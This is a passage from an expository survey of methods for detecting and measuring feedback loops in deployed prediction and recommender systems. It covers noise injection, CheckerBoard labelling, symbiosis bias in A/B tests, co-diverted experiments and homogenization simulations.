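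The detector recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. The test was fairly hard because the rules depended on the inputs as well as the score, so no single curve could describe their effect exactly. The usual error bars were too narrow. Wager and colleagues replaced them with bootstrap estimates, but used only ten resamples, so these are still rough.

The researchers planted the loop in historical logs, so the pilot shows that the method can recover a loop under fairly realistic conditions, but not that Google's live search had one. One reviewer complained that the paper gives the size of the added noise but not the natural variation in the classifier's predictions, so readers can't judge whether 0.1 was a small disturbance. Wager and colleagues replied that Google had refused to release more detail, because spammers who understood the classifier could profit from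 it.

### Subtracting the feedback

Three of the four researchers returned to the method in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015), which describes a similar loop in a classifier that predicts whether a search has commercial intent. High scores from the classifier can raise the cost of a click, which is one of its inputs.

They recommend adding the noise secretly and never giving other teams the true score. A feedback loop that runs through the true score would bypass the noise, so the regression would miss it.

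An operator can also use the estimated slope to subtract the feedback from each new prediction. Chamandy and colleagues simulated this for 100,000 cases over 52 weeks, the time until the model's next retraining. With noise of 0.1, the predictions were at first about as bad as uncorrected ones, then improved quickly but erratically. Noise of 0.7 worked well. With noise of 1.3, the predictions were poor at first, and the later gain in stability did not make up for it. The simulated loop was perfectly linear, so these results show what correction can achieve under ideal conditions.

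Correction isn't always worthwhile. By Wager and colleagues' formulas, ignoring a linear loop adds β²m to the mean squared error, where m is the average squared prediction. Correcting it adds the squared standard error times m, plus σ² for the noise. With m = 4 and the earlier figures, correction adds 0.011, so it reduces the total error only when the slope is above about 0.05. For a weaker loop, it may be better to run the experiment briefly, find the rule responsible and change it.

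### Doing without noise

Many companies would prefer not to publish predictions they know to be wrong. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, mention concerns about users' welfare and the value of the service, and note that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation currently prevents. They examine whether ordinary records that include each prediction with its inputs and outcome could be enough without added noise.

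Ordinary prediction records are generally not enough to detect feedback. A normal model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so the records never show what would have happened to the same loan applicant with a different score. If applicants with high risk scores often default, the cause could be their finances or the interest rates they were charged because of their scores. The data fit both explanations equally well.

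Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that there are exceptions. One applies when the model is more complicated than the direct relationship between inputs and outcomes. If default risk rises in a straight line with debt but the bank's score follows a curve, any matching curve in the defaults must come from the score. Another applies when the model issues categories, because applicants just above and below a cut-off are nearly identical but receive different predictions. Both exceptions assume that the effects of the inputs and the prediction add together, which the operator can't confirm from the same records. Adding noise requires fewer assumptions, and some companies already add it to their outputs to protect privacy.

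### Where the assumptions can fail

The Google detector assumes that the boost depends only on the published score. If good pages and bad pages respond differently, the regression averages their responses. In an extreme case, half the pages might have a slope of 0.2 and the other half a slope of −0.2, and the detector would find no feedback. Wager and colleagues suggest estimating the feedback separately for different groups, such as geographic regions. This helps only if the operator can guess which groups differ, so the method still depends partly on hypotheses about how the loop works.

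The method also assumes that one case's noise does not affect another case. But search results compete for attention, so a page that moves up may take clicks from the page it displaces. The regression would still detect that published scores affect later ones, but it would overstate the effect of raising all scores together. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, analyze this problem for payments to suppliers, such as drivers on a ride-sharing platform. If the platform slightly raises pay for a few drivers, they work more. Giving every driver the same raise adds less work per driver, because more drivers compete for the same passengers and each gets fewer rides.

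Wager and Xu keep the small random changes but add a model of the market to convert individual responses into the effect of changing everyone at once. This works because the drivers affect one another only through the total supply. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (2022) applies similar perturbations to people competing for a limited number of places, where everyone's behaviour also affects the score needed to get in. Both methods require researchers to know how the participants interact, which the original detector was meant to make unnecessary.

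Timing is a third difficulty. The equations let a prediction affect only the next one, but a reviewer pointed out that it could also affect later ones. Wager and colleagues replied that the regression needs only an earlier prediction, its noise and a later prediction, and that the interval between them doesn't matter. An operator could therefore compare this week's scores with the noise from two months ago. But some people respond only to a lasting change. An advertiser might raise its budget after eight weeks of high scores, and if the operator draws new noise with a spread of 0.1 every week, the eight-week average of the noise has a spread of only 0.035. To detect such a reaction, the operator would have to keep the same noise on each case for the whole period.

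Feedback through retraining is even harder to detect. The detector holds the model's weights fixed and looks for feedback through its inputs. When the operator retrains the model, the noise on each case slightly changes weights that affect every case. The positive and negative changes largely cancel out, so comparing cases with different noise would reveal little of this kind of feedback. The operator could instead take the clicks that will enter the next training set and regress them on the noise. This would show, before retraining, whether the model had influenced its future training data, but not how much the next model would change as a result. For text, the deliberate noise can be a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that can persist in a later model trained on that text.

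### Imposing a checkerboard of labels

Google's method tests whether a prediction changes the next prediction for the same case. The CheckerBoard detector of Gower-Winter and colleagues, which imposes arbitrary labels, instead tests whether predictions change what kinds of cases arrive, as when approving one type of loan attracts more applications for it. It can therefore work even if no individual case returns.

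In the standard setting, each simulated case had a single input between −1 and 1. The detector gave one label to everything below 0 and the other label to everything above it. It swapped the labels after every 1,000 cases so that a region growing for outside reasons would not always benefit the same label. Within each 1,000-case trial, it calculated how the shares of correctly and incorrectly labelled cases changed between the first 100 cases and the last 100. After 100 trials, or 100,000 cases, it compared the two sets of changes with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger than those in the other.

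The researchers ran each setting 50 times and set the test's significance level at 1 percent. With two classes to test, they should have seen a false alarm in about one run in 50. The actual rate ranged from 0 to 20 percent, so an operator can't treat the nominal level as the real risk of a false alarm. In one set of simulations, the detector raised an alarm in 10 percent of runs with no loop, 10 percent with a very weak loop, and 72 percent with a loop ten times stronger.

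A live system would also need to keep using its real model for some cases, which weakens the test. Gower-Winter and colleagues measured this effect with a model that labels everything above 0 as one class and everything else as the other, which creates its own feedback loop. They also tried dividing the input into four regions instead of two.

| Share of cases left to the model | Detection rate, two regions | Detection rate, four regions |
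|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 99% | 2% | 0% |

Even in the better version, the detector was nearly useless once the model handled half the cases. The model's own loop quickly pushed the data into a settled state, leaving little change to detect. With a model that guessed at random and so created no loop, up to 75 percent of cases could go to the model before the detector's performance fell sharply. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with imposed labels for every case and gradually handing over to the model. That might suit a new system, but few companies would let an arbitrary pattern determine most of the decisions in an established one.

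The length of each trial is also a problem, because longer trials give a loop more time to develop but leave more time for outside changes. If a cluster of cases drifts from one region to the other during a trial, the detector can report feedback that isn't there or miss feedback that is. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem and that most detectors rely on comparing stretches of data. CheckerBoard also makes such comparisons, but its alternating labels give it a control that ordinary drift alarms lack.

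### Random labels before launch

Two of the CheckerBoard researchers, Gower-Winter and Krempl, have since proposed a simpler test that an operator can run before deploying a model (*Actions Have Consequences*, 2026). The operator flips a coin to give each case one of two predictions, waits for the outcomes and checks whether they differ between the two groups. This tests only the first link of a feedback loop, from predictions to outcomes.

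They also calculate how many cases each group needs. If a fraction a of one group and b of the other has the outcome in question, then at the 5 percent significance level the number is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

Suppose 10 percent of applicants default after a favourable prediction and 12 percent after an unfavourable one. The formula gives about 1,880 applicants per group, but a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time, because the expected difference only just reaches the threshold for significance. Detecting it 80 percent of the time requires about twice as many applicants. The difference is squared in the formula's denominator, so an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many cases. Collecting that many is harder for a hospital than for an assistant with millions of users.

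Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of cases. They suggest that if an operator can't ethically or affordably run enough trials, and no other method is suitable, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model. Their calculation assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. As with the Google detector, opposite effects in different groups could cancel out, so a negative result does not rule out feedback.

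They knew of no dataset collected to study how predictions affect outcomes, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a significant effect on clicks for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). When they drew repeated samples from the men's data, the test found the effect in 9 percent of samples of 10,000 and 52 percent of samples of 100,000. The effect was tiny and clicks were rare, which makes this a demanding test of sensitivity. But an item's position is not a prediction, so the experiment did not test the method on a deployed model's feedback loop.

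## Splitting users and videos together: experiments on a video platform

The operator of a video platform may retrain its recommender every day on what people have just watched. Adding noise to individual predictions reveals little about feedback through this retraining. To measure that feedback, the operator can run two recommenders side by side and train each on the viewing it causes.

An ordinary A/B test, which assigns different recommenders to two random groups of users, or arms, can underestimate the effect of a new recommender because both recommenders often retrain on the same pool of data. Suppose the new one recommends more recent uploads. Its users' reactions show which of those videos are good, and the old recommender learns from this data and starts recommending them too. Both arms improve, so the gap between them stays small and the platform concludes that the new recommender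 achieves little.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this distortion "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In their view, a test should include a recommender's influence on its own later data, because that influence will continue after launch, but exclude one recommender's influence on the other, which exists only because the platform is running both.

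### How a test can report zero

Brennan and colleagues model a user's engagement as

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ)M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where zᵢ is 1 if user i has the new recommender and 0 if user i has the old one. The term β is the recommender's direct effect. M is the number of videos it can choose from, and δ is the benefit of each additional video. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's data affect recommendations to user i, and γ measures how useful those data are. For example, γ₀₁ applies when the old recommender learns from a user of the new one.

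Let W be the sum of these weights for an average user. If the two recommenders differ only in γ, the true effect of switching everyone to the new one is (γ₁₁ − γ₀₀)W.

Suppose the benefit depends only on which arm produced the data. Data from the new arm are worth 3 to either recommender (γ₁₁ = γ₀₁ = 3), and data from the old arm are worth 1 (γ₀₀ = γ₁₀ = 1). The true effect is then 2W. In an ordinary test with equal arms, each recommender gets half its data from each arm, so users in both arms receive a benefit of ½(3 + 1)W = 2W, and the measured difference is zero.

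A data-diverted experiment retrains each recommender only on data from its own users. The new recommender receives half as much data as it would after a full launch, so its benefit is 1.5W, while the old one's is 0.5W. The measured difference is W, which has the right sign but is half the true effect.

Unequal arms can reverse the sign of the measured effect. If only 5 percent of users have the new recommender, the same reasoning gives it 0.05 × 3W = 0.15W and the old one 0.95W, so the better recommender appears worse by 0.8W. Brennan and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to compare two arms of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. With 5 percent of users in each arm, the measured difference is 0.1W. Multiplying by 20 recovers the true effect, but only because the model assumes that every additional user's data are equally valuable. Real recommenders may gain less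 and less from extra data.

### Keeping the training data apart

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe a data-diverted experiment on one of the largest short-video platforms, which serves billions of users. They ran two experiments at the same time to test whether exploration produces better training data.

The first experiment collected training data in two arms. One arm used the normal system, while the other explored by replacing each video's predicted relevance with a random draw from the range of plausible values. A separate model was then trained on each arm's log. The second experiment used both models to make recommendations through the same system, with no exploration. Any difference in users' reactions therefore came from the training data and not from exploration at the time of viewing.

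The model trained on exploratory data made less uncertain predictions, and its users were more satisfied. Its advantage was still growing after three months, so a test that ended after a week or two would have underestimated it. This is direct evidence for the second link in a feedback loop, in which a recommender's choices affect the quality of later models.

Su and colleagues note that most industrial recommenders release a newly trained model at least once a day, so three months can cover 90 or more versions. A developer that trains a new model only a few times a year would have to pay for two training runs for a single comparison, which is a serious obstacle for language-model assistants.

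Separate logs may not fully separate the arms. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that, even without retraining, recommenders can also influence each other through shared inputs that change during the test. The number of likes on a video is one such input. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) explains that to keep the arms separate, engineers would have to count likes separately for each arm, and train and store two copies of any neural network that extracts features from images and text. Companies often run many tests at once, so the extra work and storage add up quickly.

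Separation also does not correct for bias in data collected before the test. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, warn in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that companies test new models on users whose data the existing system has already shaped. The measured effect can therefore differ substantially from the effect of a full launch.

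In advertising auctions, only the winning ad produces a record, so two models that prefer different ads soon generate different data. *BAFF* (2026) describes shared logs as rich but biased, and separate logs as unbiased but "data-starved". It reports that smaller training sets measurably worsen models in live use. It treats sharing as a matter of degree, with engineers deciding how much of the other arm's log each model should keep.

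### Dividing the catalogue

A data-diverted experiment still lets both arms recommend the same videos. This is a problem if the operator wants to know whether exploration helps more videos gain an audience. When users in one arm make an obscure video popular, it becomes popular in the other arm too.

Su and colleagues therefore randomly divided the videos as well as the users, and showed each arm's users only that arm's videos. They call this a user-corpus co-diverted experiment. An arm's share of the videos has to match its share of the users, for example 5 percent of each. If 5 percent of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get only a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get after a full launch, and the catalogue would hardly change. The researchers often also kept all of a creator's videos in the same arm, so that a video's success in one arm could not help the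 same creator's videos in another.

The control arm used the normal system. The treatment arm reserved some places for new or little-watched videos that resembled what the user had watched before. To compare the arms, Su and colleagues measured the "discoverable corpus", the number of videos that received more than a set number of positive interactions within a set period.

Simply showing a video to more people would raise this count, so they introduced a graduation threshold. Once a video had received enough positive interactions, it lost access to the reserved places and had to compete normally. Only interactions after that point counted.

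| Positive interactions after graduation | Period | Increase in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The three-month increases are similar at every level, so exploration found videos that went on to reach very large audiences, as well as giving weak videos a brief start. The normal system had been limiting its own data by rarely showing such videos, and the experiment made that loss measurable.

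The gap in the seven-day counts widened as the experiment continued. Su and colleagues found that creators in the treatment arm were producing more videos that succeeded. Bing's page-by-page experiment could not have detected a reaction like this.

The size of the effect depends on how the system explores. Su and colleagues also tested a ranking system that randomly varied its scores, and varied them more where it was less certain. In a co-diverted test, this system raised the two seven-day counts by only 5.33 and 5.66 percent. Both experiments compare one recommender with another, so neither measures what people would watch without a recommender.

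### The value and cost of a larger catalogue

Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week experiment to test whether more successful videos make viewers happier. They removed a random share of the catalogue for each user in the treatment arm. The removed videos stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared from the platform.

They also kept the number of candidates constant. To remove 20 percent, for example, the first stage would select 125 videos instead of 100, and the filter would discard about 25, leaving about 100 for the ranking stage, as before.

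The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The harm increased roughly linearly with the size of the cut. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves users' long-term experience by enlarging the discoverable corpus.

This conclusion goes further beyond the data. The experiment removed random videos, including many that the system could already recommend, whereas exploration adds videos that it would otherwise have missed. Losing videos the system could already recommend may hurt more than adding missed ones helps. Su and colleagues caution that the relationship may be linear only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off. Their measure of satisfaction is also predicted from surveys, so it could contain errors.

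In *Online Matching*, Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) describe co-diverted experiments on YouTube, which split users and videos together. They divided a catalogue of recent videos, on the order of ten million, into ten slices, and each experiment used one slice and 6 percent of users. Exploration increased the number of videos that reached various audience sizes, while overall engagement fell by only 0.05 percent.

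In another of their experiments, exploration used 1 or 2 percent of traffic, and engagement in that traffic fell by 0.16 and 0.19 percent. Yi and colleagues explain that a larger audience lets the system find the good videos sooner, so it wastes fewer recommendations on bad ones. However, they used unequal shares of users and videos, 6 percent and 10 percent, so each video had about 60 percent of the potential audience it would have after a full launch. The loss of engagement could be different after that launch.

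### Assigning whole countries

A third design, the cluster-randomized experiment, keeps the pooled data but assigns each cluster of similar users to a single arm. If the recommender learns what to show each user mainly from others in the same cluster, little information crosses between the arms.

In the earlier example, suppose a share s of the learning weight W lies within clusters. The test's estimate is then 2sW, because the benefit from other clusters is the same in both arms and cancels out. With s = 0.8, the estimate is 1.6W, which is closer to the true 2W than the data-diverted estimate of W. If s is below a half, the data-diverted estimate is closer.

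Brennan and colleagues looked for this kind of leakage in a field experiment on a recommender with millions of users. The platform had randomly assigned whole countries either to the normal system or to one that boosted recently published content. Countries are natural but imperfect clusters, because people in different countries watch some of the same videos.

During the experiment, engagement with recent content increased more in control countries that had shared more content with the treated countries beforehand, although the control countries' own system did not boost recent content. One would expect this if the shared recommender learned from treated users which new videos were good. In treated countries, the relationship between earlier sharing and the increase in engagement was close to zero.

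The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers did not randomly choose which control countries shared content with treated ones, and the countries that did may also have had tastes more similar to those of the treated countries, or more contact with them. A video that spread through friends or the press could produce the same pattern. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis is not fully rigorous evidence.

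Randomizing by cluster also makes results less precise. Brennan and colleagues estimate that the error grows by a factor of roughly √(N/C) when a platform randomizes C equal clusters instead of N individual users. With a million users in 10,000 clusters, the error would be about ten times as large. Randomizing by country would make it even larger, because there are far fewer than 10,000 countries.

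### Reweighting the pooled data

In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2024) proposes weighted training, which keeps all the data but changes how much each record counts. A separate classifier estimates G, the probability that a record with certain features came from the treatment arm. If a share p of users is in that arm, the record's weight is G/p when training the new recommender and (1 − G)/(1 − p) when training the old one. Like inverse propensity weighting, the method reweights one set of data to represent another.

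Suppose the two arms are the same size, and the new recommender shows 60 percent long videos while the old one shows 40 percent. Long videos then make up half of the pooled data. A record of a long video has G = 0.6, so its weight for the new recommender is 1.2, while a record of a short video has a weight of 0.8. After weighting, long videos make up 60 percent of the data, as they would if the new recommender had collected all of it.

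Si compared this method with three others in a simulated test with 1.28 million users. The platform ranked videos by how likely a user was to finish them and how long the user would watch, and the new version gave slightly less weight to finishing. Si repeated the test 100 times for each method. The table shows results for the proportion of short videos that users saw. The last column comes from further tests in which the two versions were identical, so about 5 percent should have shown a significant difference by chance.

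| Training method | Average error | Spread between runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.018 | 0.002 | 4% |
| No retraining during test | 0.011 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.003 | 0.015 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.002 | 0.004 | 45% |

Weighted training had the smallest average error, although its classifier was only slightly better than guessing. Separate data also gave a small average error, but the results varied widely. When only 20 percent of users had the new version, the error with separate data grew to −0.019, slightly worse than with pooled data.

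The false-alarm rates are a serious problem for anyone using these tests to detect a feedback loop. The usual significance test treats users as independent, but everyone in an arm depends on the same model, and identical models diverge when they train on different data. With separate data, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.001, while the results had an actual spread of 0.015. An operator could easily mistake chance differences in training for the effect of a new recommender. Running the test with identical versions first would show how large those differences are.

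Weighted training also has drawbacks. The platform must train two recommenders as well as the classifier, and Brennan and colleagues think the necessary probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice. Si's simulation had only ten features, plus the video's length, for each user-video pair, whereas a real system can have billions.

### Choosing between the designs

Brennan and colleagues compared their three designs with an ordinary test in a simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users accepted a recommender's suggestions. All three designs reduced the error. In the main comparison, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but the order depended on the recommenders being compared and how strongly users' tastes clustered.

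| Design | What it separates | Remaining or added bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Users | Each recommender learns from the other's data |
| Data-diverted | Users and training data | Less data than after a full launch, and shared videos |
| Co-diverted | Users and videos, so no video gets data from both arms | Less data and fewer videos to recommend |
| Cluster-randomized | Groups of similar users | Data still pass between clusters |
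| Weighted training | The mix of data each recommender learns from | Errors in the weights, and shared videos |

In Brennan and colleagues' model, co-diversion has a second bias in addition to the one from having less data. This bias is M(δ₀ − δ₁)/2, half the difference in how much the two recommenders benefit from a large catalogue. A recommender that is especially good at finding niche videos would therefore look worse in the test than it would be after launch. Clustering avoids both biases because it does not reduce the data or the catalogue.

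Another option is to switch the whole platform back and forth between recommenders. This keeps all the data and videos available, but the effects of one period carry over into the next. As Li and colleagues point out, a user may buy something after the switch because of a recommendation made before it. Demand also changes over time, as demand for umbrellas does in a rainy season.

### When an ordinary test still picks the better recommender

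A company may not need the exact size of an effect if the test at least identifies the better recommender. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary test with pooled data does this when the worse recommender explores too much, but picks the wrong recommender when the worse one explores too little.

They imagine a platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. It has two companies, one that satisfies 80 percent of customers and another that satisfies 20 percent. A "greedy" algorithm tries each once and then always recommends the one with the higher average rating. There is a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the better company's first customer is unhappy and the worse company's first customer is happy. The better company then has an average of zero, and the worse company's average can never fall to zero, so the algorithm recommends the worse company forever.

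Suppose the greedy algorithm shares its data with one that explores. The exploring algorithm occasionally sends customers to the better company despite its poor record, and their good ratings are added to the shared data. The greedy algorithm then switches to that company without having sent any of its own customers there while the record was poor. It performs better in the test than the exploring algorithm.

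Li and colleagues prove this for several standard exploration methods. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows in proportion to the number of customers. When it shares data with the exploring algorithm, its loss stays below a fixed limit while the exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing, so the greedy algorithm does better in the test even though it would do worse if each ran alone.

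If both algorithms explore but one explores too much, the test ranks them correctly, because the excess exploration harms that algorithm's own customers whether or not it shares the data. An ordinary test is therefore most misleading when a recommender narrows its own data, which is the kind of feedback loop an operator would want to find.

Their proof assumes that all customers have the same, unchanging preferences. Personalized recommenders learn less from other users, which could reduce the bias. Li and colleagues suspect that no experimental design would rank every pair of algorithms correctly, but they have not proved it.

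### Warning signs during a test

Companies usually give a new recommender to a few users, then gradually to more. Li and colleagues propose using this rollout as a check. If one recommender seems better, giving it more users should raise the platform's average performance. If the average falls instead, the recommender that seemed better may have depended on data from the other one.

The problem can stay hidden until late in a rollout. In the paper's simulation of a greedy algorithm and an exploring one, overall performance worsened sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96 percent of users. An operator who stopped at an even split would have seen nothing wrong. Keeping a small group on the old recommender after launch could also hide the problem, because that group would continue to supply exploratory data.

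A check by researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent and the University of Chicago can give a warning within a day. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) examines an advertising system that corrects each ad's score during the day, lowering it if the ad brings fewer clicks or sales than predicted and raising it if the ad brings more. The researchers tested a new version that made smaller corrections.

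The test applied the new version to 10 percent of ads and the old one to another 10 percent. The new version appeared to reduce spending on ads by 23 percent, with a confidence interval from 12 to 34 percent, although it had appeared better in simulations. The researchers attribute the result to feedback. The system generally overestimated ads, and the new version's smaller corrections let its ads build up larger overestimates. The system then pushed those ads further down the ranking than it would have if every ad had received the same treatment.

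To check this, they used the same rule to calculate the corrections for both groups of ads. At the start of the day the averages were nearly identical, but by the end the treated ads had clearly lower scores. Tencent had assigned the ads at random, so the difference probably came from the history the ads had accumulated during the test. The calculation used scores the system already produced and required no further experiment on users.

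This check detects when feedback has distorted the comparison, but it does not measure the new version's true effect. It also works only when the influence passes through a quantity the system records, such as the correction to an ad's score, so it would miss an advertiser who loses patience and leaves.

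## Simulating a recommender that makes users more alike

Experiments like those on YouTube need a platform's cooperation, so researchers who lack it often simulate a platform instead. They decide how the simulated users choose, so they know each user's true tastes and can replay the same history with a different recommender. Researchers use many of these simulations to test for homogenization, in which users' choices become more alike than they would have been without the recommender.

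Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a platform with 100 users. Algorithmic confounding occurs when a platform treats people's choices as evidence of their tastes, even though its recommendations influenced those choices. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a small example in which a film recommender learns from responses to its own suggestions. It wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes, and its recommendations to them converge. A recommender that picks films at random does not have this effect.

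### Artificial users and their choices

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, each user has 20 preferences and each item has 20 attributes. How well they match determines the item's utility, the benefit the user would get from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users know about 98 percent of an item's utility before they choose. At each step, every user takes one new item, the one with the highest value of

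known utility / rank^0.8,

where rank is the item's place in the user's list of recommendations. An item with a known utility of 0.3 in first place scores 0.3. One with a known utility of 0.9 in fifth place scores 0.25, so the user takes the worse item. Users' tastes never change. If their choices converge, it is because of what the platform puts at the top of their lists.

The researchers compared six recommenders. One ranks items by popularity. Content filtering matches items' attributes to a profile of the user, matrix factorization infers hidden preferences from the pattern of who chose what, and social filtering relies on the choices of a user's contacts. The other two, included for comparison, are a random recommender and an "ideal" one that has access to every user's true utilities.

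Ten new items arrive at each step, and the platform mixes them into everyone's recommendations. In the simpler version of the experiment, users choose among new items for 50 steps, the recommender trains once, and the simulation runs for another 50 steps. In the other version, the recommender first trains after 10 steps and then retrains at each of the remaining 90.

### Measuring overlap

To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the user the recommender represents as most similar. They then calculate the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen.

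Suppose Ana and Carl have each chosen ten items and have four in common. They have chosen 16 different items between them, so their index is 4/16, or 0.25. But people with similar tastes would choose some of the same items anyway, so Chaney and colleagues subtract the index that the same two users would have under the ideal recommender. If Ana and Carl would have only one item in common under that recommender, that index is 1/19, or about 0.05, and the homogenization is about 0.20.

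After a single training, paired users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the difference disappeared. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one raised the overlap between paired users above its level under the ideal recommender. This excess kept growing with more retraining, without a corresponding gain in utility.

This contrast does not isolate the effect of retraining. The recommender that trains once starts with five times as much data that no model has influenced. It can also recommend only items from the first 50 steps, and users never choose the same item twice, so they gradually use up the best ones.

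Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random to see whether the whole population was converging. The popularity recommender increased the overlap between paired users most. Matrix factorization and social filtering had smaller, similar effects. Content filtering had the smallest effect, but the overlap was still above the ideal level.

Some users lost more utility than others. Those who got less utility than the ideal recommender would have given them generally overlapped more with their partners. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may lose the most, because a simple model represents them poorly. The pattern fits that explanation but does not show that the overlap caused the loss.

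The study measured how unevenly choices were spread across items with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if users choose all items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all the choices. Matrix factorization and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorization concentrated their choices on fewer items. An operator who tracked only the overlap between users' choices would have missed this difference.

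### A change of one line

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce these results in *Simulation as Experiment*. They at first assumed that Chaney and colleagues had paired users by their true preferences, not by the recommender's representation of them. In Winecoff and colleagues' code, the two versions differ by one line out of hundreds.

With true preferences, the conclusion reversed for matrix factorization and content filtering, which made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. The ideal recommender made users far more alike than the random one did.

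Extending the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the recommender represents Ana and Carl as similar, but Ana's true tastes are closest to Ben's. All three have chosen ten items.

| Pair | Items in common, trained recommender | Items in common, ideal recommender | Difference in Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carl, similar according to the model | 4 | 1 | 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.20 |
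| Ana and Ben, similar in true tastes | 3 | 6 | 0.18 − 0.43 = −0.25 |

The recommender has pushed Ana towards someone unlike her and away from someone like her. Both calculations are correct, and in both, the recommender serves Ana badly, but the first would be reported as homogenization and the second as the opposite.

Pairing users by the model's representation has other drawbacks. The pairs change whenever the model retrains, and each recommender produces different pairs, so comparing recommenders also means comparing different sets of people. The popularity recommender represents all users identically, so any choice of "most similar" user is arbitrary.

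The critique therefore weakens the claim that retraining makes similar users too much alike. It also affects the finding about lost utility, which used the same pairs. It does not affect the results for random pairs or item popularity, because neither depends on the line that changed. The disagreement is about the loop's effect, not its existence, since the researchers built the loop into the simulation.

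On a live platform nobody knows users' true preferences, so an operator could not use Winecoff and colleagues' version either. The operator could instead pair users by the choices they made before seeing any recommendations, and keep those pairs fixed. New users have no such history, so random pairs may be the only option for them.

Winecoff and colleagues found similar problems of definition when they compared four simulations of "filter bubbles", in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two of the simulations attributed the narrowing to the algorithm's feedback loop, and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. But some measured whether each person's successive choices became more alike, others measured whether different people became more alike, and one measured both. In that simulation, the recommender kept each user's choices from narrowing but made users more similar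 to one another.

### Rebuilding the simulation

Much of the same team published the full replication in *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), along with an open-source simulation package. They ran each recommender 400 times, compared with ten in the original. When they paired users as Chaney and colleagues had, they got qualitatively similar results. Repeated retraining homogenized users much more than a single training did, and the random recommender stayed close to the ideal one.

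The replication took months because the original description was ambiguous. For example, Chaney and colleagues say that a simulation runs for 1,000 steps, but both of their training schedules add up to 100, the number Lucherini and colleagues used. It was also unclear whether a new item stayed in users' lists after its first step. The team tried many versions and chose the one whose results most resembled the original. The replication therefore shows that the result can come from a reasonable reading of the published method and was not an accident of ten random runs. It is weaker as independent confirmation because the original result guided the choice of version.

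Lucherini and colleagues then added creators who make their new items more like whatever users have just chosen. Each creator's output narrowed over time, even when the recommender was random, so in this simulation creators' responses to their audience were enough to cause narrowing.

The new version also exposed a weakness of the Jaccard index. Suppose Ana watches only one creator and Ben watches only another, and the two creators gradually start making similar videos. Ana and Ben still have no video in common, so their index stays at zero even as the videos they watch become more alike. The index would have the same weakness for text, since two essays can be similar in style but have no sentences in common.

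As an alternative, Lucherini and colleagues measured the distance between the average attributes of the items that two users had chosen. This distance rose above its level under the ideal recommender, which they read as homogenization. The result is hard to interpret, because a greater distance would normally mean that users had become less alike.

### How closely people follow predictions

Other simulations have tried to establish when a loop will arise. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulates a website that estimates house prices and retrains on recent sales. Two quantities determine how strongly the estimates affect those sales. Usage, p, is the probability that a buyer and seller rely on the estimate. Adherence, s, describes how far they depart from it, so despite the name, a low s means they follow the estimate closely.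 At s = 0, they agree on exactly the estimated price.

In the simulation, people who rely on the estimate settle on a price whose logarithm varies randomly around it with variance sσ², where σ² is the model's mean squared error on houses it did not train on. Everyone else pays the original price. The model's expected squared error on new sales is therefore

(1 − p)σ² + psσ² = [1 − p(1 − s)]σ².

With p = 0.7 and s = 0.3, this is 0.51σ². The measured error falls by almost half before anyone retrains the model, although it contains no new information about houses.

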